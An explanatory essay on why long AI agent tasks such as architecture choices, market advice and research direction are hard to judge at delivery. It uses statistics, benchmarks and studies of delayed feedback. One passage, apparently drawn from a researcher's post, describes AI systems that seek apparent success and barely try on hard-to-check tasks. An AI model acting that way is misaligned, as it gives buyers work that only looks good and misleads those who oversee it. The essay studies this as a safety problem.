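# Judging long AI tasks whose results are delayed, diffuse or counterfactual

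## Why some delegated work cannot be judged on delivery

A client who commissions a survey or a legal opinion usually knows less about the subject than the person who does the work, so clients have always needed some way of telling whether they got what they needed. AI agents now do a growing share of such work. An agent is a program that runs on a language model, uses software tools and carries out many steps without a person directing each one. The buyer, meaning the person or organisation that delegates the work and stands to benefit from it, tends to judge the work at delivery, when the agent hands it over and before anyone knows its consequences. That is fine for a lot of work, such as a spreadsheet whose totals can be checked immediately.

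Some buyers cannot judge an AI agent's work on delivery. For example, a payments company might ask an agent to choose the architecture of its new system (how to divide the software into parts, and how those parts exchange data). A maker of kitchen equipment might ask whether to start selling in Brazil, and the agent advises it to do so. A laboratory might ask which line of research to pursue for the next three years, and the agent chooses one. Each buyer receives a clear, well-argued document, but none can tell that day whether the agent's recommendation will serve them well.

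### Slow feedback and laborious review

People who discuss AI often call all such work "hard to verify", a label that covers two difficulties with different remedies. One is feedback latency, the time between delivery and the first evidence of how the work turned out. The other is review effort, the labour of inspecting the work itself, which more reviewers or better tools can supply.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives two examples of things that take longer to verify than to propose. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes seconds to state but years to verify for a general population. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and one of the conditions is that a solution can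 be checked in a few seconds. Wei uses the essay and the diet to illustrate slow verification, and both fail that condition, but they also differ in whether more people could speed up the check. Hiring a hundred fact-checkers would get the essay checked within hours, while hiring a hundred nutritionists would not shorten the wait for the diet's long-term effects.

One test is to imagine that the buyer could hire unlimited expert reviewers on the day of delivery, with access to the work, the agent's notes and everything else anyone knows that day. If those reviewers could settle whether the work served the buyer, the only obstacle to judging it is the effort of review. Otherwise, the missing evidence does not exist yet, and no spending on review will produce it.

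These reviewers would spot a payments system design that charges a customer twice when a connection drops, and they could build a copy of the system and test it with simulated traffic. But they would not know which features the payments company will want in three years or what each will cost to add, and much of an architecture's value depends on that. They could check every figure in the market report and remove a competitor that the agent had invented, but they could not check how the real competitors will respond to the newcomer, because that has not happened yet. They could help the laboratory even less, since the results of the experiments are what it is paying to find out. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a forum post on AI progress, relays a similar argument, common among researchers, that research taste has very long feedback loops and that even peer review often fails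 to show how much an idea will matter.

Reviewers can therefore often tell on the day of delivery that work is bad, as with the double payment and the invented competitor, but they can much less often tell that it is good.

Settling a question is also a matter of degree. Engineers can approve a bridge before anyone knows for certain that it will stand for fifty years, because the outcomes of thousands of earlier bridges let them predict this one's closely enough to act. Latency does the most harm when past cases are few, differ from the present one, or have no recorded outcomes. This is true of much corporate strategy and nearly all frontier research.

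### Delayed, diffuse and counterfactual outcomes

Evidence can be missing at delivery for three reasons. They often turn up together, but any of them can occur alone.

An outcome is delayed when it arrives long after delivery. For example, the buyer of an AI forecast of a city's population at the next census has to wait years to score it. The buyer then simply compares the forecast with the census count, without having to ask what would have happened had there been no forecast.

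An outcome is diffuse when it is spread over many small effects, each hard to tell from ordinary variation. Suppose an online shop has an agent rewrite its checkout page, then shows the new version to a random half of its visitors. The effects begin within minutes, and the shop can see from the other half how the old page would have done. But people abandon their baskets for many reasons, so the shop can't judge the new page from any single sale, only from the total over a great many visitors.

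An outcome is counterfactual when its value depends on what would have happened if the work had not been done or the advice had not been followed. Suppose an agent advises a company to accept two million dollars to settle a lawsuit. The money arrives that afternoon in one payment, but the company will never learn whether a jury would have awarded five million dollars or nothing.

Statisticians have a compact notation for this last difficulty. Write Y1 for the outcome with the work and Y0 for the outcome without it. What the work did for the buyer is the difference:

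effect of the work = Y1 − Y0

The buyer sees only one of the two terms. Suppose the kitchen-equipment maker follows the advice, enters Brazil, and earns $12 million over the next three years, up from $10 million over the previous three. Y1 is 12, and the board is pleased. If the same staff and money would have earned $13 million at home, then Y0 is 13 and the advice cost the firm $1 million. If the home market was about to shrink and staying put would have earned only $7 million, the advice was worth $5 million. The firm's accounts are identical in both cases. A firm that rejects the advice observes Y0 but not Y1.

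In Y0, "without" means without the agent's work, so the payments company would still have an architecture, chosen by its own engineers. If they would have chosen the same one, Y1 and Y0 are nearly equal, and the agent contributed little beyond saved time, however well the system runs. Y0 is often too obvious to write down, as when a firm orders a translation of a contract and would otherwise have none. The notation is useful when Y0 could plausibly be higher or lower than Y1, as in all three cases above. Methods for estimating Y0 range from randomised trials to comparisons with similar firms, and all of them substitute another case for the one that never happened.

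A research laboratory has all of these problems. Its results come late, their benefits are spread across later projects that borrow a method or avoid a dead end, and nobody can compare them with what the programme it chose not to pursue would have produced.

### What a buyer can learn, and when

Economists studying what shoppers know about products met a version of this problem long before AI. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience qualities, such as the taste of a tin of tuna, which show up only in use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot assess even after using the product, or only at great cost. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, so he cannot tell from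 the experience whether the operation was necessary.

Like a single product, a piece of delegated work can have qualities of every sort. The payments company can see before it commits whether the design document is complete, and it will find out in use whether the system goes down on busy days. It will never learn from running the system whether another design would have cost less to maintain. The market advice is a credence good, because the question the board cares about depends on Y0. It can be mistaken for an experience good because the firm lives through every month of the Brazilian venture. Darby and Karni were interested in fraud, particularly by sellers who both diagnose a fault and get paid to repair it. An agent that recommends a research direction, carries out the research and then reports on how well it is going would be in a similar position.

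AI researchers classify tasks differently. They call a task crisp if it has a clear standard of success, such as passing a set of tests for a program, and fuzzy if it doesn't. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI to do AI safety research, singles out fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise because people also make systematic errors in judging the work. One of its examples is steering a body of research and dividing resources between directions.

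A task is fuzzy when its standard for success is unclear, which is separate from how long the evidence takes to arrive. "No outage longer than an hour in the first three years" is a crisp standard, but the payments company must still wait three years to learn whether the system has met it. A client can form a view of a logo at a glance, even though the standard for a good logo is fuzzy. Unlimited reviewers help somewhat with fuzziness because they can debate the standards and vote. But if their judgement errs systematically, adding more reviewers only makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

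A patient buyer most needs to know whether waiting will help. Some work will eventually have ground truth, meaning an answer or outcome against which to score a judgment. Forecasts resolve, predictions in strategy memos come true or fail, and code works or breaks in production. Other work will have no ground truth within any period useful to the buyer. Experts who disagree about whether a conceptual research agenda is any good may well still disagree two years later. A single delivery can contain both kinds of claim. Whether "Brazilian sales will pass $5 million by the third year" will be known in time. But "Entering Brazil was better than staying out" depends partly on what would have happened if the company had stayed out (Y0), which can't be observed, so good evidence may narrow the doubt but waiting alone won't settle it.

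### Long tasks with immediate verdicts

This matters mainly because agents now do long jobs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in the hours a human expert needs, at which an agent will probably succeed half the time. METR published its newest measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

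The one-week figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a five-day task, that means a range from about two days to more than eleven. The doubling time matters more to a buyer. If it held, task length would double ten times in the three years after the payments company received its architecture. By the time the company had three years of results, they would concern a model that nobody used any more.

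METR also chose tasks whose results can be judged without delay. Its established suite consists mainly of self-contained, well-specified problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. Agents seem to do less well on everyday delegated work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people at the company still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

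The November update included some work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none useful, although newer models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. The task is fuzzy, but the score depends only on a reader's judgment of the design, so more readers could produce it faster.

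The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to real commercial work than most tests, and it plainly shows the same limit. It contains 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed, including architectural drawings, games, animations and data analyses. The projects took 28.9 hours on average, and some took more than 100. An agent gets the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%. By November 2026, according to the table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

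That is a steep rise on a demanding test, and the evaluators took only 11.4 minutes on average to reach a verdict. They could judge the work this quickly because Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories of work that inherently need time to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation, where a consultant changes a website so that it ranks higher in search results and the client has to wait to see whether it does. They kept projects that take a long time to evaluate, as long as an evaluator can do it on the spot. They also expect evaluation to take longer as AI work improves and its flaws become less obvious, and they propose using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time per project, which is the right answer when the problem is review effort rather than delayed results.

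This is a reasonable choice for a standardised benchmark, since a test that took three years to score would be of little use for tracking models that change every few months. But it means the 41.3% is only the share of projects on which the agent's work would satisfy a reasonable client at handover. Nobody later checked whether the game sold or the drawings led to a better house. The payments architecture would not have been in the index at all, because the researchers also excluded back-end development, which evaluators could not easily view on a web-based platform.

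The gap between delivery and evidence is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. An AI system that does not serve its buyer, whether through incompetence or because training has favoured whatever looks good to a rater, may seem useful until the evidence arrives. Meanwhile, the buyer gives it more work and builds on what it has already delivered. Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, described systems that seek apparent success and that "seem to barely try at all" on very hard-to-check tasks, especially conceptual and writing tasks. This is one researcher's impression of models that have since been replaced, and Greenblatt suspects that the two habits have partly separate causes. Enough reviewers would often find that kind of carelessness by reading the document, but they could not tell that a well-written recommendation was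 wrong for the buyer until the results came in.

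## How long it takes to tell good work from bad

The first few results prove very little. Before delegating, a buyer can estimate how many results are needed to tell good work from bad, how long they will take to arrive, and how many more decisions the agent will have made by then.

### How much one outcome proves

Suppose a good advisory agent's recommendations succeed 60% of the time and a poor one's 40%, and the kitchen-equipment maker has no idea which kind it has hired. It starts at even odds. A success is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely from a good agent as from a poor one. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by that ratio, so one success moves the odds to 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. One failure moves them just as far the other way. After any run of results:

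odds that the agent is good = 1.5^(successes − failures)

Only the lead of successes over failures matters. To be 95% sure, the firm needs odds of 19 to 1, which requires a lead of about 7.3 (ln 19 divided by ln 1.5). A good agent averages six successes and four failures in ten decisions, so its lead grows by only 0.2 per decision and takes about 36 outcomes to reach 7.3. Because a lead has to be a whole number, the firm must wait for a lead of eight, which takes 40 outcomes on average. After 36 outcomes, a good agent has only about an even chance of being at least eight ahead.

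The number of outcomes needed to tell good agents from poor ones depends heavily on the gap between their success rates, and it roughly quadruples when the gap halves. If a good agent's advice succeeded 70% of the time and a poor agent's 30%, about nine outcomes would be enough. At 55% and 45%, it would take about 147.

A firm that makes two big strategic decisions a year would need 18 years to collect 36 outcomes. Even that assumes each outcome is a clear success or failure, which the Brazilian venture may never be. It also assumes the outcomes are independent, but five market entries during the same recession provide closer to one outcome's worth of evidence than five.

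### Small effects in noisy results

Most advice has a small effect on an outcome, and the buyer has to separate that effect from everything else that changes the outcome. Suppose an agent's advice raises a firm's yearly profit by 5%, while profits at similar firms ordinarily vary with a standard deviation of 20%. The firm would beat the profit expected without the advice in about 60% of years if it took the advice and in about half if it didn't, so one good year is very weak evidence that the advice helped.

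The usual remedy is to compare a group of advised firms with an equally large group of unadvised ones. The number of firms needed follows from three steps:

1. With n firms in each group, the gap between the two averages has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of sd × √(2/n), where sd is the standard deviation of profit.
2. Analysts usually accept that an effect exists only if the gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the advice does nothing, chance alone produces a gap that large 5% of the time.
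3. For the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, that effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold.

So the effect has to equal (1.96 + 0.84) × sd × √(2/n). Solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (sd/effect)²

In the example, sd/effect is 20/5 = 4, so n is about 251. The test needs 251 advised firms and 251 unadvised ones, and it would still miss a real 5% gain one time in five. Detecting a 2.5% gain at the same rate would take 1,004 firms in each group. A randomised trial of AI business advice in Kenya ended with a wide confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) for much the same reason.

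Even companies with huge amounts of data struggle to measure whether their advertising is profitable. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, and the campaigns cost $2.8 million in total. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide, and an informative experiment could easily require more than ten million person-weeks of data.

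An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical retail campaign. The ads cost 14 cents per person. Over the two weeks, customers spend an average of $7 each, with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. If half of each sale is gross profit, the ads must raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. By the formula above, detecting that increase takes 720,000 people in each group.

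That would only show that the ads had some effect. The advertiser wants to know whether they were worth the money, and the ads must bring in 28 cents per person to break even. A healthy return would mean seven cents more per person, and detecting that difference takes 18 million people in each group. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably tell a 50% return from breaking even, and none could do so for a 10% return.

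Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not hold for small firms or new products, where an effect can be large relative to sales. But buyers of AI work will often find, as advertisers do, that it is much harder to tell whether the work paid for itself than whether it helped at all. They also can't rely on competition to eliminate wrong answers. Otherwise similar firms in the same industries spent vastly different amounts on advertising, which Lewis and Rao take as a sign that firms face little pressure to get their spending right when information is scarce.

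### Decisions made before the first result

While a buyer waits, the agent usually carries on working. The number of decisions it makes before the first result arrives is

exposure = decisions per month × feedback latency in months

Suppose a publisher lets an AI agent choose 30 manuscripts a month, and it takes 18 months to find out whether a book will sell. By the time the publisher has its first sales figures, the agent has chosen 540 books. If 60% of a good agent's choices succeed and 40% of a poor one's do, a poor agent will have chosen about 108 more failures than a good one would have.

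The publisher reaches a verdict after about 19 months, when it has 36 outcomes. Nearly all of that time is spent waiting for the first result, and the rest arrive within a little over five weeks. Delegating more therefore hardly helps. At 60 manuscripts a month, the verdict would come less than three weeks sooner, and 1,080 books would be chosen before the first result instead of 540. The kitchen-equipment maker, by contrast, would wait 21 years. It needs three years to see how each decision turns out, but most of the wait is because it makes only two decisions a year.

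By then either buyer will probably have replaced the model it is judging. How useful the verdict is depends on how much of the old model's judgment carries over to the new one. Suppose the publisher is 95% sure that the old model was good. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the new model shares whatever made the old one good or poor, and that otherwise the new model is equally likely to be good or poor. The publisher should then be about 82% confident that the new model is good (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%). After another replacement with the same odds, its confidence should fall to about 72%.

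The 70% is a guess, but the publisher can improve on it by giving the new model the old manuscripts and seeing which it would choose. If both models choose a book, its sales figures can be used to judge both, but if the new model chooses a book that the publisher turned down, there may be no sales figures. The new model may also have learned from its training data which books became bestsellers, which would make its choices look better than they are.

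A newer model may well be at least as good at picking books as an older one, but most of the evidence for rapid improvement comes from tasks that can be judged immediately. A model can get much better at those tasks without getting better at picking books.

### What people learn from late results

People tend to lose track of decisions whose effects have not arrived yet. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied this with the Beer Distribution Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each of the first three orders beer from the next, the factory brews it, and every order takes at least a few weeks to arrive. The only outside change is in customer demand, which rises from four cases a week to eight in week five.

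The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Orders swung wildly, and once the small rise in demand had passed up the chain, factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average. Sterman's statistical model of the players' choices suggests that this happened because, on average, they took account of only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. He compares them to a hungry diner who keeps ordering dinners each time the waiter passes until the first one arrives.

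More worryingly, most players concluded afterwards that customer demand had risen sharply and then collapsed, and they blamed the customers for their losses. Their own orders had caused the swings. The sample was small (44 players in 11 games, whom Sterman selected because they had kept accurate records), and a single game gave them little chance to learn. Still, the delays were shorter and the costs clearer than most buyers of strategic advice can expect. A publisher with 540 books in the pipeline could easily take the absence of bad news so far as a reason to delegate more.

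Misjudging the length of a delay may harm learning more than the delay itself. In *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) simulated decision-makers using four learning rules, from crude trial and error to regression. With all four rules, decision-makers reliably found the best way to divide resources when they knew the length of the delay, but they learned considerably more slowly when they misjudged it.

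In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, an earlier paper on the model, Rahmandad and colleagues simulate a plant manager who divides staff time between three activities, such as production, maintenance and process improvement. When the most valuable activity paid off late but the manager assumed that it paid off immediately, all four rules eventually did worse than a random division, which earned 74.5% of the maximum. The manager often settled on a poor division and stopped looking for a better one. The simulated manager could not question its assumption about the delay, though a sensible person might. Still, the result suggests that a buyer should write down when it expects the evidence to arrive, so that it does not mistake an early lull for failure or an early rise for success.

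In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) had members of the public and experienced managers run a simulated service firm. Longer delays led both groups towards strategies that produced quick results. The managers also trusted their existing beliefs more, so they did worse than the public when those beliefs did not fit the task.

*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, a conference paper, describes a similar simulation with 249 participants. Investing in staff was 50% more profitable in the long run than keeping labour costs down, but it cost money upfront, and longer delays made participants less likely to choose it. The effect was statistically clear but modest. Delay, random noise and the participants' backgrounds together explained only 7% of the variation in how well their chosen strategies performed.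 If buyers behave similarly, an agent that recommends quick gains will tend to look better than one that recommends slow investments, even when the investments are worth more.

A buyer might hope to avoid the wait by asking someone with good judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out when that is reasonable. Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition and Kahneman its failures, and they found to their surprise that they mostly agreed. Intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold:

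- The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues about what will happen.
- The person has had adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through practice and good feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, even though at first they could not explain how. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, and in Philip Tetlock's research experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Confidence is a poor guide to skill, since people can feel just as sure of a judgment they have no skill in making.

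Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals are often expert in some parts of their job but not others. An experienced engineer may be excellent at spotting a fault in the payments company's design but have no special ability to predict which design will be cheapest to maintain in five years, particularly if she has usually changed jobs before finding out. The buyer should therefore ask how many similar decisions a reviewer has followed through to their results, which is a much better guide than years in the profession.

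Firms may even get worse as they gain experience. Zollo (2009), in *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, argues that this is a particular danger with rare, complex decisions, because their results are hard to assess. In the mergers between American banks that he studied, the better managers thought their previous acquisitions had gone, the worse the next one performed, and this relationship grew stronger with experience.

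*Superstitious Learning Revisited* (2005), an earlier version, explains the mechanism. When managers cannot tell whether past deals succeeded, they use the number of deals as a proxy for their skill, so their confidence grows faster than their competence. The negative relationship alone could also arise because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and because managers who think they did badly may try harder next time. Zollo therefore puts more weight on the finding that the relationship strengthens with experience, though this is still a correlation in one industry. The effect was weaker in banks with more varied experience and in those that systematically wrote down what they had learned.

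A buyer who says "we have used this agent for 500 decisions without a problem" may be making the same mistake. If the results of those decisions are not in yet, the buyer can't use them to judge the agent's record, and 500 is only the number of decisions that could still turn out badly.

### Pooling evidence across buyers

A good objection to much of this arithmetic is that buyers need not learn alone, since one AI model can give similar advice to thousands of them. A provider or trade association might recruit 251 advised firms and 251 unadvised ones within weeks, and could easily collect 36 outcomes.

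Pooling helps a lot when there are too few outcomes, but it doesn't shorten the wait for them. If a thousand firms enter Brazil on the same day, they all wait three years for results. Pooling therefore works best for decisions that are common, similar and quick to show results, such as redesigning a checkout page. Thousands of shops could run the same randomised test and combine their results within days. When results are slow, one way to shorten the wait is to use early indicators that stand in for the late result.

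It works much less well when outcomes move together. If any two outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n of them carry about as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, a thousand outcomes are worth about 20, fewer than the 36 needed above. Adding more firms barely helps, since the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also 20.

Comparing advised firms with unadvised firms in the same markets solves part of this problem, because a recession hurts both groups and its effect largely cancels out. The comparison doesn't help when the advice makes all the advised firms' results depend on the same event. If an agent tells a thousand firms to borrow at variable rates and interest rates then fall, the advised firms will do better in almost every market, even though the agent was right only once.

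Advice can also change its own results when many buyers follow it. If many makers of kitchen equipment enter Brazil, they compete with one another there and leave less competition at home for the firms that stayed. The pooled result then reflects many firms taking the advice, and may be very different from what one firm would gain by taking it alone.

Pooled data also mislead when the buyers who followed the advice differed from the rest to begin with, and adding more data makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. Advertisers, for example, aim their ads at people who are already likely to buy, so comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't can overstate its effect. Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, a company that supplies data to advertisers, who in 2008 called this comparison "straightforward" and used it to find a 300% improvement. If that figure were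 right, advertising prices should have been at least ten times higher. Firms that can afford to act on an agent's advice may likewise be healthier than firms that can't.

Even a well-run comparison only shows how one version of a model served the average buyer. That may be enough for a shop with an ordinary checkout page, but it is less useful to a payments company with unusual requirements, and of very little use to a laboratory whose research question nobody else has asked.

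Someone would also have to do the pooling. Lewis and Rao expected advertising experiments to favour massive firms, because only those firms have the scale to learn much from the experiments. With AI advice, the provider has that scale, but it seldom knows how its customers' decisions turned out, and it has an obvious interest in a favourable verdict.

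## Judging software architecture decisions

Architecture decisions, such as how to divide a system into parts, are hard to reverse because later code relies on them. The payments company, for example, could let every part of its system read and write one shared database, or give each part its own data and have the parts exchange messages. Either design might pass every test at delivery and still make later changes difficult, because the tests cover only what the system does now.

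*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An agent writes a program that searches through Python code. Later the program has to search JavaScript and C++ as well, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. The first version could pass its tests whether the agent scattered rules about Python throughout the program or kept them in a separate, replaceable part, but only the scattered rules would force the agent to rewrite much of the program each time it adds languages.

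The flexible version isn't always better, though. If nobody ever asks for a second language, the extra effort is wasted. Orlanski and colleagues call every design decision "a compromise with unknown future requirements".

### When a shortcut turns into a loss

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for design or implementation choices that are convenient in the short term but make future changes more costly or impossible, a definition quoted in *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025).

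Suppose a shortcut saves the payments company 15 working days now but adds 5% to the work of every later change. The company makes 20 changes a month, each of which would otherwise take one day, so the shortcut costs it one day a month. After 15 months it has used up the saving, and from then on the shortcut is a loss. In general:

months to break even = days saved / (changes per month × days per change × extra cost)

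At five changes a month, the company would break even after five years. If it expects to replace the system before then, it should take the shortcut.

Faster agents don't remove the problem. If an agent does all the work in a tenth of the time, the shortcut saves 1.5 days and adds a tenth of a day of work each month, so the added work still cancels out the saving after 15 months. If the company responds by making ten times as many changes, that happens after about six weeks.

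The company would also struggle to notice the loss. Suppose a change takes one day on average, with a standard deviation of half a day. By the formula for comparing two groups, detecting a 5% difference takes 1,568 changes on each design. At 20 changes a month, one design would need six and a half years to reach that number, and the company has built only one of the designs.

### What happened to AI-assisted code

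*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. The researchers identified 806 adopters from the configuration files that some Cursor users add to their projects, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files. They then used a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much each group changed over the same period and subtracts the second group's change from the first's. The result is the effect of adoption, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

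In projects that used Cursor, the number of lines added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The decline in code quality lasted longer. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to understand, rose by 42%. Much of this came from the projects getting bigger. After allowing for size and pace of development, He and colleagues still found about 9% more complexity in the projects that used Cursor.

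Projects tended to slow down after their code became more complex, but He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel the speed gain, which is far more than they observed. Technical debt alone therefore probably doesn't explain why the gain disappeared. The researchers think it highly plausible that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. The configuration files wouldn't reveal this, because they show only that somebody tried Cursor. The study also measured complexity, which is an early indicator of how much work later changes will take, instead of measuring that work directly.

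Borg and colleagues measured how long a later change took. In the first phase of their experiment, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. For the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new developers, who extended them without AI. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals, and 75 completed the second phase. The median time to extend the code was 136 minutes for solutions from the AI-assisted group and 173 minutes for the rest.

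The apparent advantage for AI could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. A 5% penalty, as in the shortcut example, would be about nine minutes, which is much too small for this experiment to detect. The result makes a very large penalty unlikely but provides little evidence about the modest ones that add up over years.

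The experiment took place in late 2024, before autonomous coding agents were common, and involved a few hours' work on an application whose architecture was already in place. Developers in the first phase chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The lead author works for CodeScene, which makes the code-quality score used as a second measure. That score showed no significant difference either.

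Evidence from 2026 on coding agents is mixed. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that agents brought lasting speed gains only to projects that had not used an AI code editor before, while maintainability risks rose whether or not projects had used one. But *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises work by Larsen and Moghaddam, who found no change in the number of architectural smells (structural warning signs, such as two parts that each depend on the other) after Java projects adopted agents.

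Researchers' measurement methods may explain some of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that the same code by Devin, an AI coding agent, can appear to last longer than human code or to need changing sooner, depending on the method. Longer-lasting code is also not obviously better. People may leave a line alone because it works well or because they are afraid to change it.

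### Benchmarks that reveal requirements one at a time

Researchers can shorten the wait by writing future requirements in advance. In SlopCodeBench, an agent builds a program, gets a new requirement as soon as it has finished, and has to extend its own code. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the internal design, and it never sees the tests. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. GPT 5.5 took six minutes per stage on average, so it could finish a typical problem in about half an hour. A real project might receive the same requests over many months, but most of that time would be spent waiting for the next request.

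Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none got through a whole problem without failing a test. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. The average cost per stage more than doubled from the first stage to the last, and in 77% of runs complexity became more concentrated in a few overgrown functions.

The later stages may be harder, so this doesn't prove that poor early design caused the later failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid bloated, over-engineered code, the concentration of complexity fell by more than half, but the share of stages it passed also fell, to 9.2%. A buyer should therefore be careful about treating tidy code as a sign that later changes will be easy.

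*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested newer models on features that real projects had built up over two to ten stages. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the first stage in 83.6% of tasks but ended with a complete, working feature in only 49.3%. Across all ten agents, errors from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of later failures, and the agents hardly ever noticed those errors. But *FeatureArc* specifies how other code will call each new feature, so it gives agents less freedom over design than SlopCodeBench does.

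To find out whether inherited code makes a task harder, researchers need to keep the task the same and change the code. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They gave agents each later task twice, once starting from code by human developers and once from the agent's own earlier work. Over 1,996 pairs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. However, about two-thirds of the agents' starting versions already failed tests for earlier tasks. When the earlier code passed all those tests, the disadvantage disappeared.

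This is the best evidence that worries about agents' architecture are overblown. If most of the debt consists of failing tests, better testing at delivery would find it, and the buyer doesn't need to wait. But the tasks were small (the human developers' solutions changed a median of 17 lines) and came in sequences of only three, so a bad architecture had little chance to do harm.

In one of Pan and colleagues' cases, a design passed its tests but caused trouble later. The task was to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The human developer defined some missing names once for the whole file, while the agent repaired only the lines that the task used. Both solutions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the project had gained new code that relied on the missing names, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version.

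The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the people who wrote the new code were working with the human developer's version. With the agent's version, they would probably have noticed the missing names straight away. Any replay of a real project's history may favour the design that the project chose.

Benchmarks of this kind work best when the effort a change takes depends only on the code and the order of the requests. They leave out whatever needs real use or people, such as moving millions of customer records to a new format, an outage on the busiest day of the year, or a new engineer who doesn't know why the system works as it does. They also send much the same requests whatever the agent builds. In a real company, if the design makes it very hard to offer payment by instalments, managers may stop asking for it, and the lost sales won't appear as a maintenance cost.

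### What a buyer can do

The payments company can use the same method on the day of delivery. First it needs rival designs, which are easy to get. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) cites work showing that the wording of a prompt alone can lead agents to build structurally different systems for the same task. The company then has an agent build a basic version of each design and make the same plausible future changes to all of them, rerunning the earlier tests each time. It should repeat each change several times because agents' results vary between runs. It should also hide the list of changes from the agents that produce the designs, so that they don't tailor their designs to it.

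Suppose design A takes 15 days less to build than design B. In the replay, adding a second currency takes 30 days on A and 5 on B, and splitting a payment between several sellers takes 25 days on A and 10 on B. If the company thinks it has a 40% chance of needing the first change and a 20% chance of needing the second, the expected extra work on A is 13 days (0.4 × 25 + 0.2 × 15). That is less than the 15 days A saves, so A is slightly better. If the chance of needing a second currency is 50%, the expected extra work is 15.5 days, and B is better.

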